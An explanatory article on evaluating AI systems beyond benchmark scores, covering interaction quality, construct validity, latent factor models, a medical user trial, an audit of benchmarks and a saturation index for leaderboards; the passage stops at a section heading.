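# How to evaluate AI systems for human-centred objectives: interaction quality, benchmark saturation and the alternatives

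## What benchmarks measure and what people want from AI systems

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems rely mostly on benchmarks to judge how good those systems are. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. An evaluator runs several systems on the tasks and ranks them by their scores. Much of this testing now concerns large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer whatever a user types (the prompt).

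In most of these tests, the prompts come from a file and a program or a hired rater scores the answers, so nobody is using the system for their own purposes. Outside the tests, people mostly use the same models in conversation, ask half-formed questions, and then do something with the answers. A human-centred objective concerns what happens to those people, such as whether the system understood them, whether they can check what it produced, and whether they make better decisions. A benchmark score may or may not be good evidence that a system meets such an objective.

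### From a task to a score

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reprints a typical item from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and general subjects. The question is how many people believed, before Richard Nixon resigned, that he should be removed from office, and the options are 79%, 98%, 33% and 57%. The evaluator's program sends the question and options to the model, often after a few solved examples that show the format, and compares the letter in the reply with an answer key. A match scores 1, anything else scores 0, and the average over all items is the model's accuracy. Blind guessing among four options gives about 25%, so that is the baseline rather than zero.

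A coding task needs a different rule, because many programs can be correct. Suppose the prompt requests a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. A program runs the model's code on tests that the model hasn't seen: [3, 1, 2] must give 2, [7] must give 7, and [4, 1, 3, 2] must give 2.5. Code that sorts the list and returns one middle element passes the first two tests but fails the last, so it scores 0 under the usual all-or-nothing rule. The pass rate, which is the share of tasks on which the code passes every test, depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that solves a task on 30% of independent tries has a 1 − 0.7⁵ chance, about 83%, of solving it at least once in five. Neither figure measures whether the person who wanted the function can read the code.

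Summaries and translations have no answer key, so evaluators have long compared them with a reference text by a human writer and counted the words or phrases that the two share. This overlap is easy to compute, but an output with the wrong meaning can still score highly. The output "do not call an ambulance now" contains every word of the reference "call an ambulance now", in order, so it recovers 100% of the reference even though it means the opposite.

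The other common metric is the win rate. Two systems answer the same prompt, and a judge (a person or another language model) picks the better answer. A system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, usually with a tie counting as half, so sixty wins, thirty losses and ten ties give a win rate of 65%. The win rate depends on the system's opponents and the judge's preferences, so it can rise by ten percentage points because a weaker rival joined the comparison.

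### Why fixed tests took over, and Goodhart's law

The simplest reason to test AI systems without people is that including them takes more money and time. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested three language models on medical questions both with and without people. The version without people included 236 exam questions, which a computer can run unattended. The researchers recruited 1,298 participants for the other version at £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in fees alone. Three doctors wrote the cases and four more answered them. Data collection took nearly eight weeks in 2024, and the researchers replaced 98 participants because the models failed to respond in time. The results appeared in February 2026, when all three models were old.

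Fixed tests are also repeatable, since anyone can run the same items again, and they let laboratories compare results without coordinating. Critics of benchmarks accept these advantages. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) agree that comparability across laboratories matters and call fixed tests a useful and often necessary proxy for capability, but argue that the field has sacrificed validity for comparability.

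The qualities that make a fixed test convenient also make it easy to optimize for. Goodhart's law is popularly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Among models that nobody has tuned to a medical exam, a high score probably goes with medical knowledge. Once developers choose training data by what raises the score, they select for everything that raises it, including familiarity with the question format and contamination (the presence of test items in the training data). Scores then rise but become a weaker indicator of medical knowledge. The best systems may also all score near the maximum, which is called saturation, and the test can then no longer rank them.

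If a company trains its models to raise user satisfaction, the law applies to that measure just as it does to multiple-choice exams.

### What people want instead

There is no agreed list of human-centred objectives. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that these objectives resist universal solutions because the answer depends on whom one asks and how one defines harm and benefit. One of its examples is a model that helps doctors take clinical notes. The doctor is the user, but the patient has at least as much at stake in whether the notes are right. An evaluator therefore has to decide whose objective counts before measuring anything. Still, three broad objectives cover most of what benchmark scores leave out.

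Interaction quality is how well a system and a person work together over an exchange. It includes whether the system asks for clarification when a request is unclear, how the two recover from a misunderstanding, how much effort the person spends and how good the result is for them. A model can do well on every exam question and still interact badly, for example by confidently answering a vague request instead of asking what the person meant.

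Generalisation is performance on tasks and users that differ from those the developers prepared for. Brodsky's article for IBM, *Beyond the leaderboard*, defines it in terms of inputs, as good performance on material that differs in structure or style from the training data. Standard tests are weak at measuring performance across different users. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, object that current evaluations treat everyone as one "universal" user, because researchers or online crowdworkers typically write the prompts. Maarten Sap, a Carnegie Mellon researcher whom Brodsky interviewed, has found that models often fail when users write in dialect or informal language. Adding more items in standard English to a test set would not reveal these failures.

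Long-term alignment with intent means that a system keeps serving what a person wants, on reflection, over many conversations and months. Ibrahim and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply would pass a standard safety test, yet the student's decisions and emotional dependence gradually shift. The definition includes "on reflection" because the student may want the conversation every evening but, after thinking about it, wish they still made decisions alone. Testing replies one at a time cannot show whether a system meets this standard, because the effect is on the person and builds up slowly.

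### The first framework for evaluating the interaction

The call to evaluate modern language models on the interaction itself dates from December 2022, when Lee and colleagues introduced the HALIE framework. Researchers on dialogue systems had already studied parts of the problem. Lee and colleagues combined these parts in HALIE and tried it on five tasks, from quizzes and crosswords to writing metaphors.

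They recorded each session as a trace, a list of what was on the screen and what the user did next. When the user clicks a button, the software builds a prompt from the screen, sends it to the model and displays the reply, and the cycle starts again. An evaluator can measure such a trace along three dimensions:

- the final output, or the process that led to it
- the view of an outside judge, or that of the person who took part
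- quality (is it accurate?), or preference (did the person enjoy it, would they use it again?)

Three dimensions with two options each give eight combinations. An ordinary benchmark covers one of them, a third party's judgement of the output's quality.

For the quiz, 342 crowdworkers answered MMLU questions like the one about Nixon, half of them with a model's help. They could paste in the question, rephrase it or try a query of their own, such as one about Nixon's approval rating after Watergate. On the nutrition questions, the model that was least accurate by itself was the best assistant. People often cite this kind of reversal, but it deserves some caution because the pool held only six nutrition questions and the paper describes such results as being in the minority. Across all subjects, people averaged 69% correct with the strongest assistant and 48% to 54% with the other three.

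In the crossword task, users rated a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 significantly more helpful than the other models, but it led to significantly more correct letters on only one of five puzzles. On another puzzle, people did worse with it. Lee and colleagues suspect that users mistook fluent, confident misinformation for help. Because users can misjudge how much a model helped them, an evaluator needs to measure both their ratings and their results.

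### One request for health advice at four levels

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort evaluations into four levels, according to how much of the real situation they let vary. One of the ten cases in the trial by Bean and colleagues can illustrate all four levels. Someone has a sudden, severe headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light, and asks what to do. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and the right advice is to seek emergency care.

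Evaluation at the model level concerns what training has put into the model. The nearest evidence is the exam: Bean and colleagues took questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, on the conditions in their ten cases. The models typically cleared the 60% pass mark. (Strictly speaking, an exam score is already a set of responses to fixed prompts, but people usually read it as a fact about the model's knowledge.)

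At the response level, the evaluator fixes the input and scores the output. When given the full text of each case, the models named at least one relevant condition in 90.8% to 99.2% of replies, depending on the model. They chose the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, in 48.8% to 64.7% of replies.

At the interaction level, where participants consulted these same models themselves, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, who mostly used search engines or trusted websites, did better on conditions and about equally well on actions. The headache case suggests how the models' knowledge got lost in the interaction. One participant wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o advised getting immediate medical attention. Another wrote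 of a "terrible headache" and was told it might be a migraine and to rest in a dark, quiet room, as Science News reported in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

Science News seems only half right to treat this as a small change of wording with a large effect, because "suddenly" is a detail a doctor would want and would ask about if they didn't hear it. A test that supplies the complete case in advance can't detect a failure to ask, because no detail is missing.

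The deployment level adds the service around the conversation, including who the users are, what rules the provider sets, whether a nurse reads the transcript, and who is responsible for mistakes. In one conversation in the trial, a UK participant received both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number. A health service could prevent that by telling the model which country the service is in. The trial did not evaluate deployment, since its participants read about a headache instead of having one. It also tested models from 2024, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer models' better exam scores will carry over to real users.

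### Why the same model behaves differently

Vishwarupe and colleagues write the behaviour of a deployed system as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffold and C is the context of use. The scaffold is the software around the model, such as its standing instructions, memory, search tools and user interface. The context of use is the users, the subject and the oversight.

They imagine two clinical services built on the same model, M. Deployment A passes each question straight to the model and returns the first reply. Deployment B has instructions to collect the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything, so it responds to a question about a drug interaction with further questions, while A returns an answer. Because both deployments use the same M, no score computed from M alone can distinguish them. At the response level, the evaluator holds S fixed.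 S varies at the interaction level, and both S and C vary at the deployment level.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that a system's behaviour can't be deduced from its model alone. The model could still be a good guide to behaviour in practice. If better models behaved better under nearly every scaffold, evaluators could keep ranking models without their scaffolds and lose little.

An experiment in the same paper provides some evidence against that convenient case. It tested three models under four scaffolds, from a plain chatbot to one with explicit instructions to help the user check the answer. Two coders, who did not know which scaffold had produced each of the 180 transcripts, rated from 0 to 2 how well each transcript brought out the assumptions and uncertainties a user would need for checking. With the checking instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 0.42 to the maximum of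 2.00. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under every scaffold. Llama 4 Scout responded only weakly and scored highest as a plain chatbot.

Each pairing of model and scaffold had about fifteen transcripts, and the coders rated the text, not whether anyone went on to check anything. But a gap between 0.33 and 2.00 under the same instructions is large, so an evaluator has to test each model and scaffold together rather than measure them separately and add the results.

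## Defining what to measure and at what level

Before choosing a test, an evaluator should write down the claim the result must support. "Model X is good with patients" is too vague to test. "The X app helps adults check its answers about their medicines" is better because it names the system, the users, the subject and the benefit. It also determines what level of evidence is needed, since a claim about people using an app needs evidence from the interaction or deployment level, however good the model's exam results are.

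Companies track clicks, retention and completed tasks in their live products. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that these figures show whether a product meets the company's goals, which may not be the user's, and so reject the view of some people that such data makes new benchmarks unnecessary. In the logs, someone who accepts a wrong answer about their medication and closes the app looks the same as a satisfied user.

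"Helping someone check an answer" is a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly. An evaluator has to infer it from indicators, which are things one can count or rate. Openness to experience and "reasoning" in a language model are also constructs, but height is not, because one can measure it directly with a tape measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure.

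### From a claim to scored indicators

The construct first needs a definition. For the medicines app, it could be the extent to which users can tell the app's right answers from its wrong ones in reasonable time, using what it gives them and what they can look up. It also helps to write down what the definition leaves out. This one leaves out whether users like the app and whether its answers are accurate, since an app that is right 99% of the time could still be impossible to check.

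Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the difference with someone who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, and asks whether a potassium supplement is safe. One reply advises caution and offers to say more if the user shares their blood results. Another says that it assumes healthy kidneys and no other drugs that raise potassium, gives the normal range for potassium in the blood, and names the test that would settle the question. Only the latter gives the user much to check. An evaluator could turn that difference into four indicators:

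- **Text score:** two coders give a reply 0 if it contains only an answer, 1 if it adds reasons or caveats, and 2 if it states its assumptions and a check that the user could carry out.
- **Error detection:** participants read twenty replies, ten of them with a planted error, and accept or reject each one.
- **Confidence:** participants say how sure they are of each decision, and the evaluator compares this with how often they are right.
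- **Effort:** the evaluator records how many minutes each decision takes.

Suppose that participants using a plain version of the app accept 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, a difference of 20 percentage points. With a version that lists its assumptions, they accept 85% and 35%, a difference of 50 points. The evaluator uses the difference because someone who accepts everything would get a perfect score on the right answers alone, but has a difference of 0, as does someone who rejects everything. If half the answers are right, participants make the correct decision on 60% of them with the plain version and 75% with the other. If they feel 80% sure in both cases, their overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) falls from 20 points to 5.

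The text score is by far the cheapest of these indicators because it needs no participants, but that also means it can't support the claim about users by itself.

### Four kinds of validity

Content validity is the extent to which a test covers what it is meant to measure. If every error planted in a set of medical answers is a wrong dose, which can be checked against the leaflet in the box, the test leaves out errors of omission, such as failing to ask about kidney disease. The evaluator should list the ways an answer can be wrong and include test items for each.

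An indicator has convergent validity if it agrees with other indicators of the same construct. Across ten versions of the app, those with higher text scores should also have higher error detection. An indicator has discriminant validity if it agrees less closely with measures of other things. If text scores correlate at 0.3 with error detection but at 0.9 with reply length (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), the coders are probably rewarding length.

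Researchers differ on how strict the discriminant requirement should be. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) requires scores on theoretically distinct capabilities, such as reasoning and social intelligence, to be uncorrelated. A looser version requires only that they correlate less than two measures of the same capability do. The looser version is more useful for language models, because nearly all their benchmark scores correlate to some degree.

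A result has predictive validity if it forecasts something outside the test. For example, a trial of error detection has it if people who detect errors well in the trial also catch them at home over the next month. For human-centred objectives, predictive validity is the most important kind of validity and usually the most expensive to establish.

### What 445 benchmark papers did

Benchmark authors often skip these steps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, covering machine learning from 2018 to 2024 and language processing from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those papers, excluded 77, and recorded how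 each remaining benchmark defined, tested and scored its subject.

Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others had no formal way to tell whether a difference in scores was due to chance. About half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

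The appendix reports how many papers had compared their results with a more realistic setting, which matters even more for human-centred claims. For example, a paper might compare medical exam scores with how well the model supports doctors in practice. The reviewers found such a comparison in only 23 papers, about 5%, and counted another 119 benchmarks as realistic in themselves.

The review does not cover benchmarks that companies released without peer review, or any from 2025 or later. Usually only one expert read each paper, and on the 46 papers that two experts read, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The percentages are therefore approximate, but the shortage of statistical testing is too large for coding errors to explain.

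Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight parts and tried it on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems.

| Recommendation | What it involves | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State the scope and measure sub-skills separately | Clear definition, but reading and logic share one score |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for unrelated skills and answer formats | Arithmetic slips can lower the score |
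| Use representative items | Sample the whole range and vary the wording | Diverse, human-checked problems, but no rewordings |
| Acknowledge reused data | Report the source's weaknesses | Not an issue, since all the problems were new |
| Prepare for contamination | Test for leaks and keep some items secret | No secret items, and models do worse on similar new problems |
| Use statistics | Justify the sample size and report uncertainty | Large sample, repeated runs with standard deviations |
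| Analyse errors | Find out whether failures come from the construct | No analysis |
| Justify validity | Connect the task to the claim | Comparison with other maths sets, but no link to reasoning in general |

They judge GSM8K to be generally valid for grade-school maths but less clearly valid for "logical reasoning". The same scores can thus support a narrow claim but not a broad one. Evaluators still have to decide which checklist items matter most. For the medicines app, an unrepresentative set of errors would do more damage than a missing comparison with older benchmarks.

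### Measuring validity with a latent factor model

Convergent and discriminant validity both concern correlations, so an evaluator with scores for many models can estimate them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) does this with a latent factor model, a standard tool in psychology. Psychologists ask many people many questions and look for a few hidden traits that explain why some answers correlate. Kearns's paper and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) both apply this method to AI, with benchmark tasks as the questions and language models as the people.

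For each language model, the equation is

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of the model's benchmark scores and f is a shorter list of its hidden capabilities. L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each benchmark depends on each capability, and e is the error specific to each benchmark, such as error caused by a confusing instruction.

Suppose there are two capabilities, mathematics and factual recall. A model is one standard deviation above average in mathematics and half a standard deviation below average in recall, so f = (1, −0.5). If a contest-maths benchmark has loadings of 0.8 on mathematics and 0.1 on recall, the predicted score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.75 standard deviations above average. If the model scores 0.60, the error is −0.15.

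Nobody knows f or L in advance, so software finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between benchmarks across all the models. If the two capabilities are independent and the scores are in standard units, the predicted correlation between two benchmarks is the sum of the products of their loadings. A school-maths benchmark with loadings of 0.7 and 0.1 should correlate with the contest at 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.57. A geography quiz with loadings of 0.1 and 0.7 should correlate with the contest at 0.15. The maths benchmarks have convergent validity because both have positive loadings on mathematics, and discriminant validity because the quiz has a lower loading on it.

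Kearns fitted such models to the scores of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between parts was 0.64. In the ordinary latent factor model, a single factor explained 72% of the variance that the factors captured, and larger language models (those with more parameters) scored higher on it. Kearns concludes that this factor is a proxy for size, and proposes a "structured capabilities" model that includes size explicitly and lets scores rise along an S-shaped curve from the level of guessing to 100%. This model has three substantial factors, which explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the captured variance.

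The results don't fully support the conclusion about size. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size found almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to be mainly responsible for breaking up the dominant factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. The new model predicted scores on unseen parts with a lower average error than a rival method did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

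### The defence that benchmarks share one general capability

If a general capability underlies most benchmark scores, there is a good case for relying on benchmarks. A system that is strong on one task would tend to be strong on others, including untested ones, so even a benchmark with poor content validity could rank systems correctly.

A lot of evidence supports such a factor. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' results on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the figure at 90%, though from only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder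 version of MMLU.

It is less clear how many other capabilities exist alongside the general one. *One Capability or Many?* points out that the number depends as much on the rule for deciding which factors to keep as on the data. It also finds that structural tests of validity, which examine how benchmarks relate to each other, and predictive tests give different results for economic benchmarks.

The defence of ordinary benchmarks is strong for ranking models on further tests of the same kind. But all these data come from models working alone, and Kearns concedes that BIG-Bench Hard does not assess whether systems are aligned with users' intentions. An evaluator could test the defence by adding a measure of error detection to the table of scores for several dozen systems. If error detection loaded highly on the general factor, that would justify relying on ordinary benchmarks, but none of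 these studies included such a measure.

The general factor also weakens claims about specific abilities. If a maths benchmark correlates with a geography quiz as strongly as with another maths benchmark, it provides little evidence of a separate mathematical ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats the overlap between benchmarks as a limitation of current testing. Averaging more benchmarks of the same kind would give a steadier estimate of the general factor but would not show whether users can check an answer.

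### An audit of 16 benchmarks

Vishwarupe and colleagues looked for benchmarks that score such qualities. Two trained coders from outside the research team read the papers and documentation of 16 benchmarks and rated each benchmark on eight dimensions of interaction. They scored a dimension 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was partial or incidental, and 2 if the benchmark explicitly measured it. The table shows how many benchmarks received each score.

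| Dimension | What earns a 2 | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Clarifying an unclear request | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Steerability | User control over how the system works | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Verification support | Helping the user check the output | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Multi-turn retention | Keeping track of earlier turns | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Grounding | Building and repairing shared understanding | 2 | 4 | 10 |
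| Repair burden | Who does the work of fixing problems | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Personalisation | Adapting to a particular user | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Workflow | Realistic policies, review and authority | 1 | 10 | 5 |

No benchmark scored any points for verification support. Tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents on simulated users, earned the only point for steerability. Benchmarks designed around interaction each covered a different part of it. Rifts scores whether a model asks for clarification, CURATe scores whether it remembers safety-critical facts about the user, and Common Ground scores how partners coordinate on a puzzle.

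Benchmarks built on data from real people can still fail to measure interaction. WildBench takes its tasks from over a million logged conversations but scores only a single reply to each. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, partly measures clarification, retention and grounding. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena but measures none of the three.

The zeros for verification support depend partly on strict coding. One coder gave HELM, a broad suite of tests, a 1 because it includes explanation metrics. The other gave it a 0 because those metrics serve researchers, and the team settled on the lower score. MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard also received 0, even though they have models write out their reasoning and the rubric gives a 1 for explanations that the benchmark does not evaluate as an aid to users. A more generous coder could have given all three a 1, but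 none would have reached 2, so the finding that no benchmark in the sample measures verification support still holds.

Elsewhere the coding looks lenient. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, received a 1 for workflow. Overall agreement between the coders was high (0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but agreement on specification was only 0.58 in the main group of eleven benchmarks. The researchers also chose the benchmarks themselves, and their sample includes neither HALIE nor trials like the medical one. They accept that a rubric from another research tradition would produce a different audit.

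### The same scaffold on three models

The scaffold experiment with Claude, GPT-4o and Llama applied three of these dimensions to transcripts instead of benchmarks. Of its fifteen prompts on medical, legal and technical subjects, twelve left out important information and three were decoys that included it. Claude Opus 4.7 had these average scores (out of 2) on the incomplete prompts:

| Instructions to Claude | Specification | Steerability | Verification support |
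|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain chatbot) | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.33 |
| State confidence, assumptions and ways to check | 0.25 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

Each scaffold mostly raised the quality it targeted, but the checking scaffold left GPT-4o's verification support unchanged and lowered Llama 4 Scout's from 1.25 to 0.50. A developer who tested the checking scaffold only on Claude would have misjudged its effect on the other two models.

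Each average is based on only twelve transcripts, so the study could have missed a modest effect on GPT-4o. The coders also disagreed at first about borderline cases. For example, they split between 1 and 2 on a reply warning that drug interactions vary with kidney function, which the model could not verify. They discussed such cases, tightened the definitions and rescored the same transcripts, so their final agreement is higher than it would be on new ones. The scaffold was hidden from the coders, but they could probably infer its use when a reply listed its key assumptions.

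A more serious problem is that the checking instructions ask for almost exactly what the rubric rewards. Claude's 2.00 therefore shows that it followed the instructions, but doesn't show that users would catch more errors. Across all scaffolds, Claude averaged 0.75 for verification support on the decoys, which were complete prompts, and 0.79 on incomplete prompts, so it added caveats about equally often whether or not information was missing. Users may learn to skip caveats that appear even when they aren't needed, and scoring only the text would not detect this.

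### A profile in place of a single score

Claude's results also show what an average can hide. Across the three dimensions, the plan-and-approve scaffold averages 1.00 and the checking scaffold 0.75. A single score would favour the former, although it has the lowest score of all four for verification support. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers report a profile with six fields instead. For Claude with the checking scaffold, it could look like this:

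| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Level of the claim | Interaction (though no real users took part) |
| Model-level evidence | Not reported |
| Interactional evidence | Specification 0.25, steerability 0.00, verification support 2.00; other five dimensions not measured |
| Scaffold | Varied across four sets of instructions |
| Context of use | Medical, legal and technical prompts; users and oversight unspecified |
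| Scope of the claim | With these instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 states assumptions and ways to check on incomplete prompts of these kinds |

Fields in the profile may be marked "not measured". A company could mark every interactional field this way and still advertise its product as safe, but reviewers would see the mismatch at once. The profile doesn't determine which of two products a buyer should choose, and the researchers leave open how to compare profiles from different laboratories.

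They also suggest that evidence from one level sets an upper bound on what anyone can claim at higher levels. Their own experiment suggests that this bound does not apply to performance, because Claude scored far higher with the checking instructions than as a plain chatbot. A bare model's score may underestimate or overestimate how well the finished product performs.

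## Testing whether a benchmark is saturated

A benchmark can measure its construct well and still be useless for choosing between two systems. When the five best models all score between 98% and 99% on a maths test, a buyer who picks the highest scorer is choosing mostly by chance. An evaluator should therefore check whether the benchmark still separates the top systems before trusting its ranking.

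Leaderboard scores alone don't show whether a benchmark is saturated, because a four-point gap between models can be reliable on one test and due to chance on another. The saturation index comes from a study of 60 language-model benchmarks at ICML 2026 (a machine-learning conference). The basic idea is to divide the gap between the top models by the gap that chance could produce.

### Calculating the index

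1. Take the five best scores. Write the highest as p₁ and the fifth-highest as p₅, both as fractions.
2. Count the test items, n, and convert them to an effective size, n^α. With α = 1, every item counts in full. A lower α discounts them, which makes sense if items overlap, since ten questions about one theorem are weaker evidence than ten about different theorems.
3. Calculate the standard error of the gap, which is roughly how far apart two equally good models would land by chance: SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₅(1 − p₅)) / n^α].
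4. Divide the gap by the standard error to get the normalised range: R = (p₁ − p₅) / SE.
5. Convert this to the index: S = exp(−R²).

S is 1 if the top five tie exactly, and it approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. The researchers class an S of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. Their published values correspond to α = 0.5, so the effective size is the square root of the number of items.

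MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition maths problems. In the study's data, OpenAI's o3 led with 99.2% and the fifth-ranked model scored 98.2%. The effective size is about 22, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points and R is 0.30. That gives an S of 0.92, so the one-point gap is almost no evidence of which model is better at maths.

### How much depends on α

Now imagine a medical benchmark with 400 questions. The best model answers 92% correctly and the fifth answers 88%.

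| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective size | 20 | 400 |
| Standard error of the gap | 9.5 points | 2.1 points |
| R | 0.42 | 1.89 |
| S | 0.84 | 0.03 |

The same scores can make the benchmark highly saturated or hardly saturated, depending on one exponent. The 0.03 is also not proof that the models differ, because an R of 1.89 falls just short of 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at 95%. A gap that just reaches that threshold has an S of 0.02, so nearly the whole scale from 0 to 1 covers gaps that would fail an ordinary significance test, if the standard error is right.

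The choice matters for real benchmarks too. The study gives the details for five of them, from which one can recalculate S with α = 1:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | S with α = 0.5 | S with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
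| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

Setting α = 1 gives the textbook standard error, but this is too lenient for comparing the first and fifth models. The textbook formula is for two models chosen in advance, and the gap between first and fifth is by construction the widest among the five. If all five were equally good and their errors were independent, chance alone would produce an average R of about 1.6, which corresponds to an S of 0.07. For five models, R would have to reach about 2.7 before the gap counted as significant. Setting α = 0.5 is very harsh, because it treats 10,000 questions as if they were 100. An evaluator who uses the index should report it for both values and be suspicious of any verdict that changes between them.

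An evaluator who has the results for each question can use a better check, because both models answered the same questions. Suppose that, in the medical example, the leader alone got 24 questions right, the other model alone got 8 right, and they otherwise succeeded or failed together. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, divides the difference between these two counts by the square root of their sum, which gives 16 / √32 = 2.8. That is clearly significant for two models chosen in advance. But if the leader alone got 48 right and the other alone got 32, the result is 16 / √80 = 1.8, which isn't. The overall scores are 92% and 88% in both cases, so an evaluator can't run this test from a leaderboard that publishes only totals.

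A cruder approach is to give models the same rank when their scores are too close. Scale AI's leaderboard *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* computes a 95% confidence interval for each model. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. In the medical example, the intervals are roughly 89% to 95% and 85% to 91%. They overlap, so the two models would share a rank if they were the only ones on the leaderboard. The rule is cautious because two intervals can overlap slightly even when a direct test finds a difference.

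### Saturation or stagnation

The index doesn't measure how close scores are to the maximum. MATH-500 and LiveBench both have an S above 0.9, but the top models on LiveBench scored only about 79%. MATH-500 is saturated because its top models get almost everything right. LiveBench shows stagnation, meaning that its top models can't be told apart even though they still get about a fifth of the test wrong.

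A saturated test has little left to measure, but when a test is stagnating, the evaluator needs to find out why models have stopped improving on it. The leading models may share a real weakness, in which case the test is still useful for anyone trying to fix it, or the remaining questions may be broken.

Broken questions also lower the highest score a model can legitimately reach. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. GPT-4.1's score of 90.2% is therefore about three points below the achievable maximum, rather than ten. Without an estimate of the error rate, an evaluator could mistake saturation for stalled progress and wait for score gains that aren't possible.

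### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

The researchers found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high. The count of 29 includes stagnating benchmarks like LiveBench, and a larger α could only lower it. It is best read as the number of benchmarks whose top scores had bunched together, not the number that models had mastered.

Larger test sets were less saturated, partly because the standard error in the formula depends on the number of questions, n. If the medical benchmark had 10,000 questions instead of 400, with the same two scores, S would fall from 0.84 to 0.41 even at α = 0.5. The result is still a good reason to write larger tests, because extra questions make it possible to detect smaller differences between models. It is much weaker evidence that large tests are harder for developers to optimise against.

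The share of benchmarks that were saturated also rose with age, from 42.9% of those released within the past two years to 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this raw trend was not statistically significant. Age and test size did stand out in a regression that accounted for several other properties. The regression included nine kinds of property but only 60 benchmarks, so I would call that result suggestive.

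Surprisingly, benchmarks with private test data were about as saturated as public ones, and the researchers advise against relying on private data for long-term protection. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the study could hardly have detected even perfect protection. The benefit of keeping test data private therefore remains unproven.

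Benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and because the two groups were of similar age, this comparison is fairer than most in the study. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Tests written by experts held up better than crowdsourced tests of comparable age. Such findings can become outdated quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 97.5% on the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, one of the study's examples.

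### Why top scores bunch together

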